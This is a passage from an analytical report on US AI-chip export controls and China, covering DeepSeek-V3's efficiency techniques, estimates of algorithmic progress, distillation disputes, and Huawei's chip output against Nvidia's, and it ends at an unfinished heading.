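SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may now reverse the old arrangement by training in China and running inference abroad, AIAIAI.FYI reports. Much inference can run on smaller blocks of chips, so a Chinese company could serve foreign users from several unlinked data centres and stay below the rule's limit in each. Training in China would be harder because developers would need many more Chinese chips, licensed Nvidia chips or smuggled ones, and in November Nvidia was not shipping even the H200 to China.

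Chinese companies could also move training to the United States, where Nanos and colleagues point out that they may lawfully build data centres and use them from abroad. That would be an odd result for a policy meant to limit Chinese computing power. However, American officials could inspect a data centre in Texas, or order it to shut, far more easily than one in Johor. A Chinese company would have to weigh that risk before spending billions of dollars on one.

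Data centre capacity for other customers may move less. American cloud companies can still bring advanced chips into all five countries without the new licence, so they could take over some of the space that Chinese customers leave. A Malaysian or Singaporean company lacks that exemption and might prefer to build its next data centre in a country like Japan, where it would not need a licence unless it served large Chinese customers. Data centres serving those customers need a licence wherever they are, and the bureau has promised only to review each application case by case.

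## Whether chip scarcity caused Chinese efficiency gains

Chinese developers also learned to get more out of the chips they had. The best-documented example is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. Some of its most important methods came from American companies with plenty of chips, and developers everywhere were becoming more efficient at the time, though critics of the controls often cite the model as proof that scarcity makes developers inventive.

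### How DeepSeek-V3 saved computation

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through dozens of layers. In a "dense" model, every token uses all the parameters in every layer. DeepSeek-V3 has a mixture-of-experts design, which splits the largest part of most layers into many small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores 256 experts and picks the eight with the highest scores. The token passes through those eight and one shared expert that every token uses. The layer then adds up their results, giving more weight to the chosen experts with higher scores.

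DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that training took 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a large dense model from Meta. The design works well only if the experts are about equally busy, since otherwise some chips sit idle while others finish. DeepSeek therefore adjusts each expert's score after every training step, lowering it if the expert received too many tokens and raising it if it received too few.

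Latent attention mainly saves memory. When a model writes a new token, it refers back to all the earlier ones, and it stores numbers called keys and values for each of them to avoid recalculating them. DeepSeek-V3 compresses these into a much shorter list, which takes about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52, on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek can therefore serve more users with each chip.

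DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic in training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so if one number in a large group is unusually big, scaling the group to fit can reduce the small numbers to zero. DeepSeek limited this loss by scaling numbers in small groups, in some cases only 128 at a time.

DeepSeek also found that the H800 lost precision when adding up long lists of 8-bit products, with an error of nearly 2% in one test. Its engineers therefore moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products, and kept the most sensitive calculations at 16 or 32 bits. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, stayed within 0.25% of the loss from training with 16-bit numbers.

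### How DeepSeek dealt with slow links

DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s in servers of eight chips each. To comply with US rules, Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. Mixture-of-experts models move a lot of data, because a token's eight experts can be on eight different servers. For DeepSeek, moving the data took about as long as the calculations, so the chips would have spent about half their time waiting if they had done one and then the other.

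DeepSeek first limited how much data crossed the slow network between servers. For each token, the router could choose experts on at most four servers. The token crossed the network only once for each server, and faster links inside the server then carried it to the right chips.

The company also wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which lets a chip calculate with one batch of text while data for another batch is in transit. If this eliminates all the waiting, it nearly halves the training time. However, the method uses 20 of each chip's 132 processor cores only to move data.

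Finally, DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, a common method that splits a single calculation among several chips. The chips must constantly exchange partial results, so the method needs very fast links inside each server. DeepSeek's engineers saved enough memory elsewhere to train without tensor parallelism.

### What the $5.6 million left out

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
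| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which turns the model into a useful assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

These costs, from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, exclude earlier experiments, some of them large. To test 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained a model of about 230 billion parameters on roughly a trillion tokens, then compared it with a 16-bit version. Together, the two runs would have needed about 8% as many operations as the final pretraining run.

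The $2 is an assumed rental price. Buying 2,048 chips at $30,000 each would cost about $60 million, before servers, networking and electricity. The total based on that rental price also leaves out salaries and the cost of training an early version of R1, whose reasoning DeepSeek copied into V3 during post-training.

The $5.6 million is a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating the final run, but it is a poor guide to the cost of developing the methods. A company with scarce chips might have used a large share of them on experiments to make that run cheap.

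### Which methods answered the controls

| Method | What it saves | Would a developer with H100s want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | Yes |
| Latent attention | Memory when serving users | Yes |
| 8-bit training | Time and memory | Yes, because the H100 has the same 8-bit hardware |
| At most four servers per token | Traffic between servers | Probably, because its network between servers is no faster |
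| DualPipe | Time spent waiting for data | Probably, for a model with experts on many servers |
| No tensor parallelism in training | Traffic inside servers | Less so, because its links inside servers are more than twice as fast |

Only the last method in the table is a clear response to the part of the chip that Nvidia had slowed. Zhao and colleagues write that tensor parallelism was inefficient on the H800 because of its limited links. They also present the eight fast network cards in each server as compensation for those links, but Nvidia's standard H100 servers have eight cards of the same speed. The four-server limit would make sense on H100s too, because faster links inside each server would make the network between servers an even more obvious bottleneck.

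Many of the other methods already existed. DeepSeek cites research on mixtures of experts from 2017 and 2021 by Google engineers, who had some of the best computing facilities in the world. In Hicks's terms, DeepSeek mostly adopted and refined a known method when it used mixtures of experts. Latent attention is a better candidate for induced innovation, since DeepSeek introduced it in an earlier model in 2024. But any company with many users would like to serve more of them per chip, even without a shortage.

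This doesn't rule out a role for scarcity. In its papers, DeepSeek writes mostly about keeping costs down, while Liang complained about the shortage of chips. The two motives are hard to separate in practice, since a shortage may lead a company to put engineers to work on savings that a richer rival would postpone.

The controls more clearly limited the size of DeepSeek's cluster. Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". DeepSeek evidently wanted to use its efficient methods on a cluster several times larger, so a lack of chips could still hold it back.

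### Hunyuan-Large and the Chinese models of 2026

Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024, was trained on a different restricted product, the H20. Gupta and colleagues examined the model's published code and found communication software that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format that requires a chip from 2020 or later, and networking settings that indicate data-centre chips. The A100 and H100 also fit this evidence, so identifying the chip as the H20 depends on Tencent's own description of the project.

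Tencent combined a mixture-of-experts design with general-purpose methods, including a 16-bit number format from Google and Microsoft software that splits a model across many chips. Gupta and colleagues point out that American university labs use similar methods because they can't get enough good chips either. That supports the idea that scarcity encourages efficiency, but it also means that developers can have a reason to be efficient without an export ban.

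Gupta and colleagues put the H20's performance at three quarters of the H100's, which is much too high for training, even though the H20 has more memory. If arithmetic is the bottleneck, a training run that takes a month on 1,000 H100s would need about 6,700 H20s to finish in the same time. Hunyuan-Large therefore shows that Tencent could train a strong model on weak chips, but not that it needed unusually little computation to do so.

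The leading Chinese models of 2026 are harder to use as evidence. If the US allegations that their developers used banned chips are true, neither DeepSeek's V4 nor Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows what a company can do with only the chips US rules allow.

The compute used to train V4 can be estimated indirectly. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from an American start-up, reports matching the larger version of V4 with about a fiftieth of the compute, which is around half of what GPT-3 took in 2020. This implies roughly 8×10^24 FLOP for V4, about twice as much as V3. Much of the improvement from V3 to V4 must therefore have come from something other than a larger pretraining run, such as better methods, better data or distillation.

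### Comparison with the long-run trend

Developers around the world have been reducing the compute needed for a given result for years, so an efficient Chinese model is not by itself a sign that chip scarcity induced the innovation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of this trend. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, or a halving every six months. Also in 2025, Gundlach and colleagues used open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware to estimate a threefold improvement a year, or a halving every seven and a half months.

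DeepSeek-V3's training efficiency looks fairly ordinary compared with GPT-4's, though extraordinary compared with that of another American model. V3's pretraining took about 3.7×10^24 FLOP, at 250 billion operations per token. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier, at about 2×10^25 FLOP, five to six times as much. On a trend where the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, it would fall about sixfold over that period. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so its real gain was larger, but probably not far above the trend.

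Llama 3.1 405B came out five months before V3. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text with nearly ten times as much computation, yet V3 did better on most tests. Based on the trend, the computation needed would fall by about a third in five months. But Meta chose a dense model because it was simpler to train, so a large part of the difference comes from a known method that Meta decided not to use.

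In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested where such gains come from. They took one published model design and one public training dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared their scores on ten benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, which means the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 13 months.

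That is slower than the other estimates, but Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, several hundred thousand times less than DeepSeek-V3 took. They think that data quality may matter less for large models, and that better designs have mainly helped by making very large training runs possible. But if data quality matters nearly as much at full scale, clever uses of chips explain only part of why Chinese models improved.

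Companies with more chips may also gain more from some of the same methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10^25 FLOP. If methods scale this way, companies with large clusters have more reason to develop them, as Acemoglu's market size effect predicts. American companies that copy a method might also gain more from it than a Chinese company did on a small cluster.

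### Efficiency gains without export controls

If scarcity were the main source of efficiency, companies with the most chips should improve their methods relatively slowly. OpenAI published some relevant data on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki (2026) released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki also proposed that developers use this measure to agree on shared safety standards.

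METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then analysed the data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

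These are improvements in prediction, and part of the recent one may come from extra compute, since OpenAI could have lowered its loss by training for longer on more chips without becoming more efficient. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied the research accumulated in that time all at once and used more compute. If so, efficiency and scale both improved, but research did not suddenly accelerate sevenfold.

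There are also doubts about the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test sample was small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect the comparison, but he doubts that this explains the shape of the curve. In the same data, pretraining changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 nearly three years later. DeepSeek was improving quickly during those years, so someone who thinks that abundance makes developers complacent could point to them.

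But OpenAI's models also improved in ways that pretraining loss doesn't measure. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's later reasoning model o3. The two had similar pretraining losses, but o3 had a capability score of 149, against 127 for GPT-4o. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and receives feedback on its answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) gives a similar warning about pretraining loss and includes a curve showing that it has also fallen for Anthropic's models. Pretraining loss therefore doesn't show whether American or Chinese developers became more efficient overall.

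Magic is a more direct test of scarcity without export controls. This American company can legally buy any chip it can pay for, but it has far fewer than the large labs and gives this as its reason for working on efficiency. In September 2026 it reported matching the larger version of DeepSeek V4 with much less compute: 48 times less in tests on private computer code, 45 times less on research papers and 127 times less on worked solutions to maths problems. These tests measure how well the models predict text, so the advantage might be smaller in finished products.

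Magic's results suggest that a shortage of chips can lead a developer to become more efficient even when the developer simply lacks the money to buy more. They also make it harder to argue that export controls are especially effective at producing efficient models. But many start-ups have few chips and hardly any have achieved results like these, so scarcity is clearly not enough on its own.

### Counting papers on efficiency

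If the controls changed what Chinese researchers worked on, the change might be visible across thousands of papers, not just in a few famous models. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 about saving compute or memory. They report that after the 2022 export controls, Chinese researchers put relatively more emphasis on these topics, as Chinese use of open-weight models also increased.

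They sorted papers into six categories by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "quantization", "GPU-hours" and "memory footprint". The categories are model compression, cheaper fine-tuning, efficient inference, efficient training, memory saving and models for small devices. For each category and quarter, they subtracted the American count from the Chinese count, then subtracted the same difference for the third quarter of 2022, the last one before the controls:

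(China − US in a given quarter) − (China − US in the third quarter of 2022)

This measure can rise even if nobody changes what they work on. Suppose Chinese contributions to efficiency research grow from 1,000 to 2,000 a quarter while American ones grow from 800 to 1,200. The gap grows from 200 to 800, so the measure rises by 600. But if total AI research also doubled in China and grew by half in the United States, efficiency's share of each country's research would be unchanged. This scenario is realistic because Jin and colleagues also find that Chinese AI publishing grew sharply relative to American publishing.

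Jin and colleagues also count each author's contribution separately, so a paper by ten researchers in China adds ten to the Chinese total. A trend towards larger Chinese teams would therefore look like a trend towards efficiency research. Jin and colleagues calculate their margins of error as if the contributions were independent, although all ten come from one decision to write a paper, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than they report.

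The chart's description gives the third quarter of 2020 as the baseline, while the methods section gives the third quarter of 2022. The later date is more likely, because the data begin in 2022. That leaves only three quarters of data from before the controls, too few to establish the earlier trend. ChatGPT also came out less than two months after the controls, and the rush of research on language models that followed would have led to more papers on making them cheaper even without the controls.

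Some of the categories also have little to do with the chips that Washington restricted. A researcher who shrinks a model to fit on a phone or a factory sensor counts towards the total, but these controls never targeted phone chips. The category for efficient training is much more relevant and would be the best one to examine separately.

Jin and colleagues could address the main problem by calculating efficiency papers as a percentage of all Chinese AI papers and subtracting the same percentage for the United States. They could also count each paper once and start the count several years earlier. If the Chinese share then rose after October 2022, and rose most for efficient training, the counts would be decent evidence that the controls redirected research. The current counts are compatible with that explanation, but also with ordinary growth.

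### Distillation as a substitute for compute

Distillation also saves compute, since learning from a stronger model's answers takes much less of it than finding good answers through trial and error. DeepSeek used the reasoning of its own R1 model to improve V3, and American labs routinely distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The White House accusation against Moonshot followed in July. Public evidence does not show how much Claude's answers contributed to Kimi K3.

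DeepSeek had already answered similar suspicions about V3 in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. It acknowledged that some web pages in V3's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied including them deliberately. That is plausible, since such text was widespread on the web by 2024. A developer that doesn't intend to copy its rivals may therefore still benefit a little from their computation.

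If each of Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 7 billion, or 0.05% of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. That is too little to replace pretraining, but it could have replaced a good part of the costly work of teaching a pretrained model to reason, write software or use tools, because a few billion well-chosen tokens can improve a model substantially at that stage.

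Distillation complicates any claim that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient. If a Chinese company trained its model partly on Claude's outputs, the training looks cheap partly because Anthropic paid to develop some of the model's skill. The Chinese company does save money, but only as long as American companies keep building stronger models and fail to protect them from distillation.

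It is also hard to attribute copying mainly to chip controls, because any developer half a year behind has a reason to copy the leader, however many chips it owns. The controls probably make copying more valuable to Chinese developers by leaving them less compute for their own experiments. Measuring that effect would require comparing them with developers elsewhere that were equally far behind but could buy chips freely.

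### Evidence that would settle the cause

Researchers can't compare DeepSeek's efficiency before and after the October 2022 controls, because Liang founded the company in 2023. They could make that comparison for Tencent and Alibaba, which were already training language models before the controls. They would need to know how much compute each model used, when the company trained it and how well it performed on a common test. They could then check whether the two companies' efficiency improved faster after 2022 than that of American and European developers with similar budgets.

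A better comparison would be between Chinese companies. Some had large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, some rented the best ones abroad, and others relied on H20s or Chinese chips. If scarcity caused the gains, companies that lost access to good chips should then have improved their efficiency faster than companies that kept it. The October 2023 rule, the H20 restriction of April 2025 and the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres each changed access on a known date. Researchers would have to measure models both before and after post-training to reduce the influence of distillation.

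If the companies that lost access improved more slowly, this would suggest that a lack of chips for experiments mattered more than the incentive to save. In the earlier delay calculation, scarcity would then have lengthened their halving time instead of shortening it.

A developer could test individual methods more quickly by running smaller versions of DeepSeek-V3 on both H800s and H100s and looking for the best settings on each. If the best design for the H100 also used experts, latent attention and 8-bit numbers, the H800's slow links were not the reason for those choices. DeepSeek might still have adopted them sooner because it could not get enough chips of any kind. The best evidence of that would be its internal research plans and records of chip use from 2023 and 2024, which it has not published.

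## Whether export controls are replacing Nvidia with Chinese chips

A Chinese developer that can't get enough Nvidia chips can buy Chinese ones. Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to an interview with Jensen Huang in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it had 34% and Huawei had 28%. These are shares of chips shipped, not of computing power, and Huawei's best chip does about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

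### What a substitute needs

The processor needs a factory that can print very small transistors. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, can fit about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre on the process it uses for Nvidia's newest generation. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes on older ones, which is slower and more expensive.

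Larger chips are more likely to contain a defect that ruins them. At a defect density that leaves 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone processors working, about 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, and only about 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies. This is probably why Huawei shrank each of the two processor dies in its main AI chip from roughly 665 square millimetres in the 2025 Ascend 910C to 400 in the 2026 Ascend 950.

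High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently the tighter limit. A teardown of the 910C found memory from South Korea and processor dies from TSMC, which Huawei had bought through a shell company. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM before the December 2024 controls, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume. About half of Huawei's 2026 chips therefore probably use slower memory. These chips can process a user's prompt fairly well but are less suited to writing the answer, which requires reading the model's weights from memory again for each new token.

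Huawei competes best on the links between chips. Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 weaker ones. The Huawei system draws nearly four times as much power as the comparable Nvidia one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huawei is also preparing systems of 8,192 chips, but distant chips in these must share connections, so performance will depend on how well software places related work on nearby chips.

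Software can matter as much as hardware. On one Nvidia system, changing only the program that served the model raised output per chip from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens a second. CANN, Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's CUDA, is much less mature. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's Ascend chips, found that the Ascend version of a popular serving program had only some of the Nvidia version's features, and that the features available varied from release to release.

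### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch AI converts each company's chips into the number of H100s that would have the same arithmetic speed on paper.

| Epoch AI's central estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100 equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100 equivalents, 2028, if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million |

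Huawei's output looks much smaller relative to Nvidia's when measured in computing power rather than in chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, or 6% at the upper end of its range. A report summarised by TrendForce gives similar figures of 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The report assumes that Huawei will make five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, so the decline comes entirely from Nvidia's faster growth.

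Nvidia's worldwide output is a high bar for Huawei, however, because Huawei mainly has to replace the chips China would have bought. If China had bought a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would have received the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s, and Huawei's production would cover nearly 40% of that. Huawei would have made some of its chips even without the controls, so the share the controls caused is smaller.

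Comparisons of single chips depend on the number format. Tom's Hardware places the 950PR, the version with slower memory, between the H100 and H200. Epoch AI puts the 950 at half the H100's speed with 8-bit numbers. The 950 runs twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, and the H100 doesn't support the 4-bit format. This may explain much of the disagreement. The 8-bit comparison is more relevant to training.

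Huawei's lower price makes its chips more competitive for some uses. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT, the version with HBM, costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer about the same memory speed per dollar. A company that mostly wants to serve an existing model may therefore lose less by switching to Huawei than a company that wants to train a new model.

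### Who sells AI chips in China

TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports the latest market shares from the research company IDC. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

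Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 chips and Huawei's rose by at most 270,000, so Huawei replaced no more than about half of the missing units. The change in computing power is harder to work out. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's share or whether it counted the B200 and B300.

If all 678,000 Nvidia chips were H20s, they would provide as much computing power as about 100,000 H100s. Huawei's shipments would equal about 340,000 H100s, assuming the average strength Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's 2026 chips, so Huawei would already be supplying about three times as much computing power as Nvidia. If the Nvidia chips were all H200s, Nvidia would be supplying about twice as much as Huawei. That is unlikely because few licensed H200s had arrived by July, but smuggled Blackwell chips could still put Nvidia ahead.

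Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, said in September that the company's Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, as ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports. IDC's count doesn't support this for the first half of the year, though his claim could be true of revenue or of later months.

### Controls on chips and controls on tools

US controls on finished AI chips push Chinese developers towards domestic suppliers such as Huawei, but controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) keep those suppliers from making enough chips to meet demand. If the United States restricted only finished chips, Huawei would have a guaranteed market and could buy the machines to serve it. If the restrictions covered only machines, Huawei could make few good chips and most Chinese developers would keep buying Nvidia's.

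This weakens the argument that Washington could hold Huawei back by letting Nvidia sell more chips in China. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, more Nvidia sales would mostly give Chinese developers more compute without reducing Huawei's production. Those sales could still hurt Huawei later by giving developers less reason to improve its software and investors less reason to fund new factories. Once Chinese factories can make more chips than buyers want, competition from Nvidia would hurt Huawei immediately.

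The main limit on Huawei's chip supply has already shifted from SMIC's manufacturing capacity to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Millions of Ascend dies a month would need at most 20,000 of those wafers, so SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck. According to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Epoch AI, CXMT should increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. By then, the weakness of each chip will account for more of Huawei's shortfall.

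Chinese toolmakers gain customers from the tool controls. They held about 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened. Their share was 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. In etching and thin-film deposition, two of the main steps in making a chip, it reached 40%. Most of these gains probably came in factories that make older chips, so they don't yet show that China can replace the machines it needs most. Tao quotes the Chinese telecoms expert Xiang Ligang, who calls the most advanced lithography machines a remaining bottleneck.

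The controls leave open one promising way to improve Chinese chips. Huawei plans to stack processor layers, which would fit more transistors into the same area without smaller patterns, and China can still import most of the bonding machines this requires. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, rose from about 27% in early 2025 to 45% by the fourth quarter. But Huawei does not expect to use stacking in an Ascend chip until 2030, and Nvidia is likely to do something similar in 2028.

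### Beijing's own pressure on buyers

Some of Nvidia's losses in China come from Chinese policy. *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (China Money Network, 2026) lists the Chinese government's import approval requirements among the causes of Nvidia's difficulties. The government has also encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and, according to CSIS, was planning to cap imports of advanced AI chips. In 2024 it reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

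China's drive for self-reliance in chips began years before the controls. The government has spent an estimated $150 billion on it since 2014, but in 2025 Chinese factories met about 30% of domestic demand, far short of the 70% target. Like Castro, CSIS credits the controls with changing Chinese buyers' minds about domestic chips, which it says years of state pressure had failed to do.

This is plausible for toolmakers, whose market share had stayed low through years of state support. The wider evidence is less clear. CSIS finds that the move to Chinese suppliers is clearest in older, ordinary chips, which US controls mostly don't cover. Buyers may have feared that Washington would restrict those chips next. They may also have followed official guidance or found that Chinese products had become good enough. Counting Chinese purchases isn't enough to tell these motives apart, or to determine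 how much of Beijing's guidance was a response to the controls.

### What decoupling did to companies

Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, used combined patent data from the two countries to measure, field by field, how separate their technologies had become and how much each depended on the other. They then compared the results with companies' patents, productivity and market value. The two countries' technologies became more integrated during the first two decades of the century. SCCEI's *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling and Dependence*, a Stanford University brief on the study, says China's dependence on American technology peaked in 2009, well before the chip controls.

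When Chinese and American technology decoupled in a field, Chinese companies patented more in the short term but had lower productivity and market value after two to three years. American companies lost about half as much market value, and their patenting did not detectably change. According to SCCEI's *How Does “Decoupling” Affect Firm Performance and Innovation*, the pattern suggests that Chinese companies were spending money to reinvent existing technology. A few years after a field decoupled, China also depended more on American technology.

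The findings on US sanctions bear more directly on Huawei. Han, Jiang and Mei (2026) report that sanctions hurt the targeted Chinese companies and their customers, while their Chinese suppliers became more productive and produced more original inventions. Both sides of the dispute could cite this result, because if AI chips follow the same pattern, the controls would harm Huawei and the developers that use its chips but help memory makers and toolmakers such as CXMT and Naura.

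The working paper is weaker evidence about the controls themselves, because it dates from January 2022, before Washington restricted AI chip exports to all of China, and it finds only a correlation between decoupling and later performance. Chinese companies also had policy incentives to file patents, so more patents may not mean more useful inventions.

### Training on Chinese chips

Developers have found Chinese chips easier to use for running models than for training them. In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Its 2026 model, V4, was reportedly trained on Nvidia chips, but it can also run on Ascend chips.

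Other developers have since trained large models on Chinese hardware. The main cases come from the developers' own papers, *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) and *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), and from two news articles, 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026) and James's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (2026).

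| Model | Chinese chips | Work done on them |
|---|---|---|
| TeleChat3 (China Telecom), 105 billion to over 1 trillion parameters | Thousands of Ascend chips | All training |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan), 1.6 trillion parameters | Over 50,000, reportedly Ascend | All training, and inference |
| Xing 4, 285 billion parameters | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Pretraining |
| Ernie 5.1 (Baidu) | Baidu's own Kunlun chips | Training |
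| JuZhou 1.0, an image model | 224 Hygon chips | Training |
| DeepSeek V4, 1.6 trillion parameters | 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Post-training by a Huawei-led team |

LongCat-2.0, which the food-delivery company Meituan released in June 2026, is the most impressive model trained on Chinese chips. Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens in a little over a month and reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved version. If the cluster's chips were as powerful as the average Huawei chip of 2026, it would equal about 30,000 H100s, roughly fifteen times the computing power of the cluster DeepSeek used for V3. *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) compares the model's size with that of DeepSeek's flagship, but models of the same size can differ in ability.

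Switching to Chinese chips took a lot of work. Meituan started in 2023 and had to write many of the basic routines that Nvidia's software would have provided. Huawei and the Chinese company iFlytek had more than a thousand engineers working on a similar project at its peak. JuZhou's developers also had to repair individual routines before training was stable. A small developer could not easily take on this much work, although each project produces software that others may be able to use.

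DeepSeek is now contributing to that software. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of several of its tools, and Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, reports that on 1 December DeepSeek published the program it uses to serve models on Ascend. Hess (2026), in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*, reports that DeepSeek is also influencing the design of Huawei's future chips.

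DeepSeek also reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on the Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* says Liang Wenfeng told investors to expect the first deliveries of Huawei's training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026.

Chinese chips have not ended the shortage. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that on 6 December 2026 Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, gave his company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power.

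### Figures that would settle the dispute

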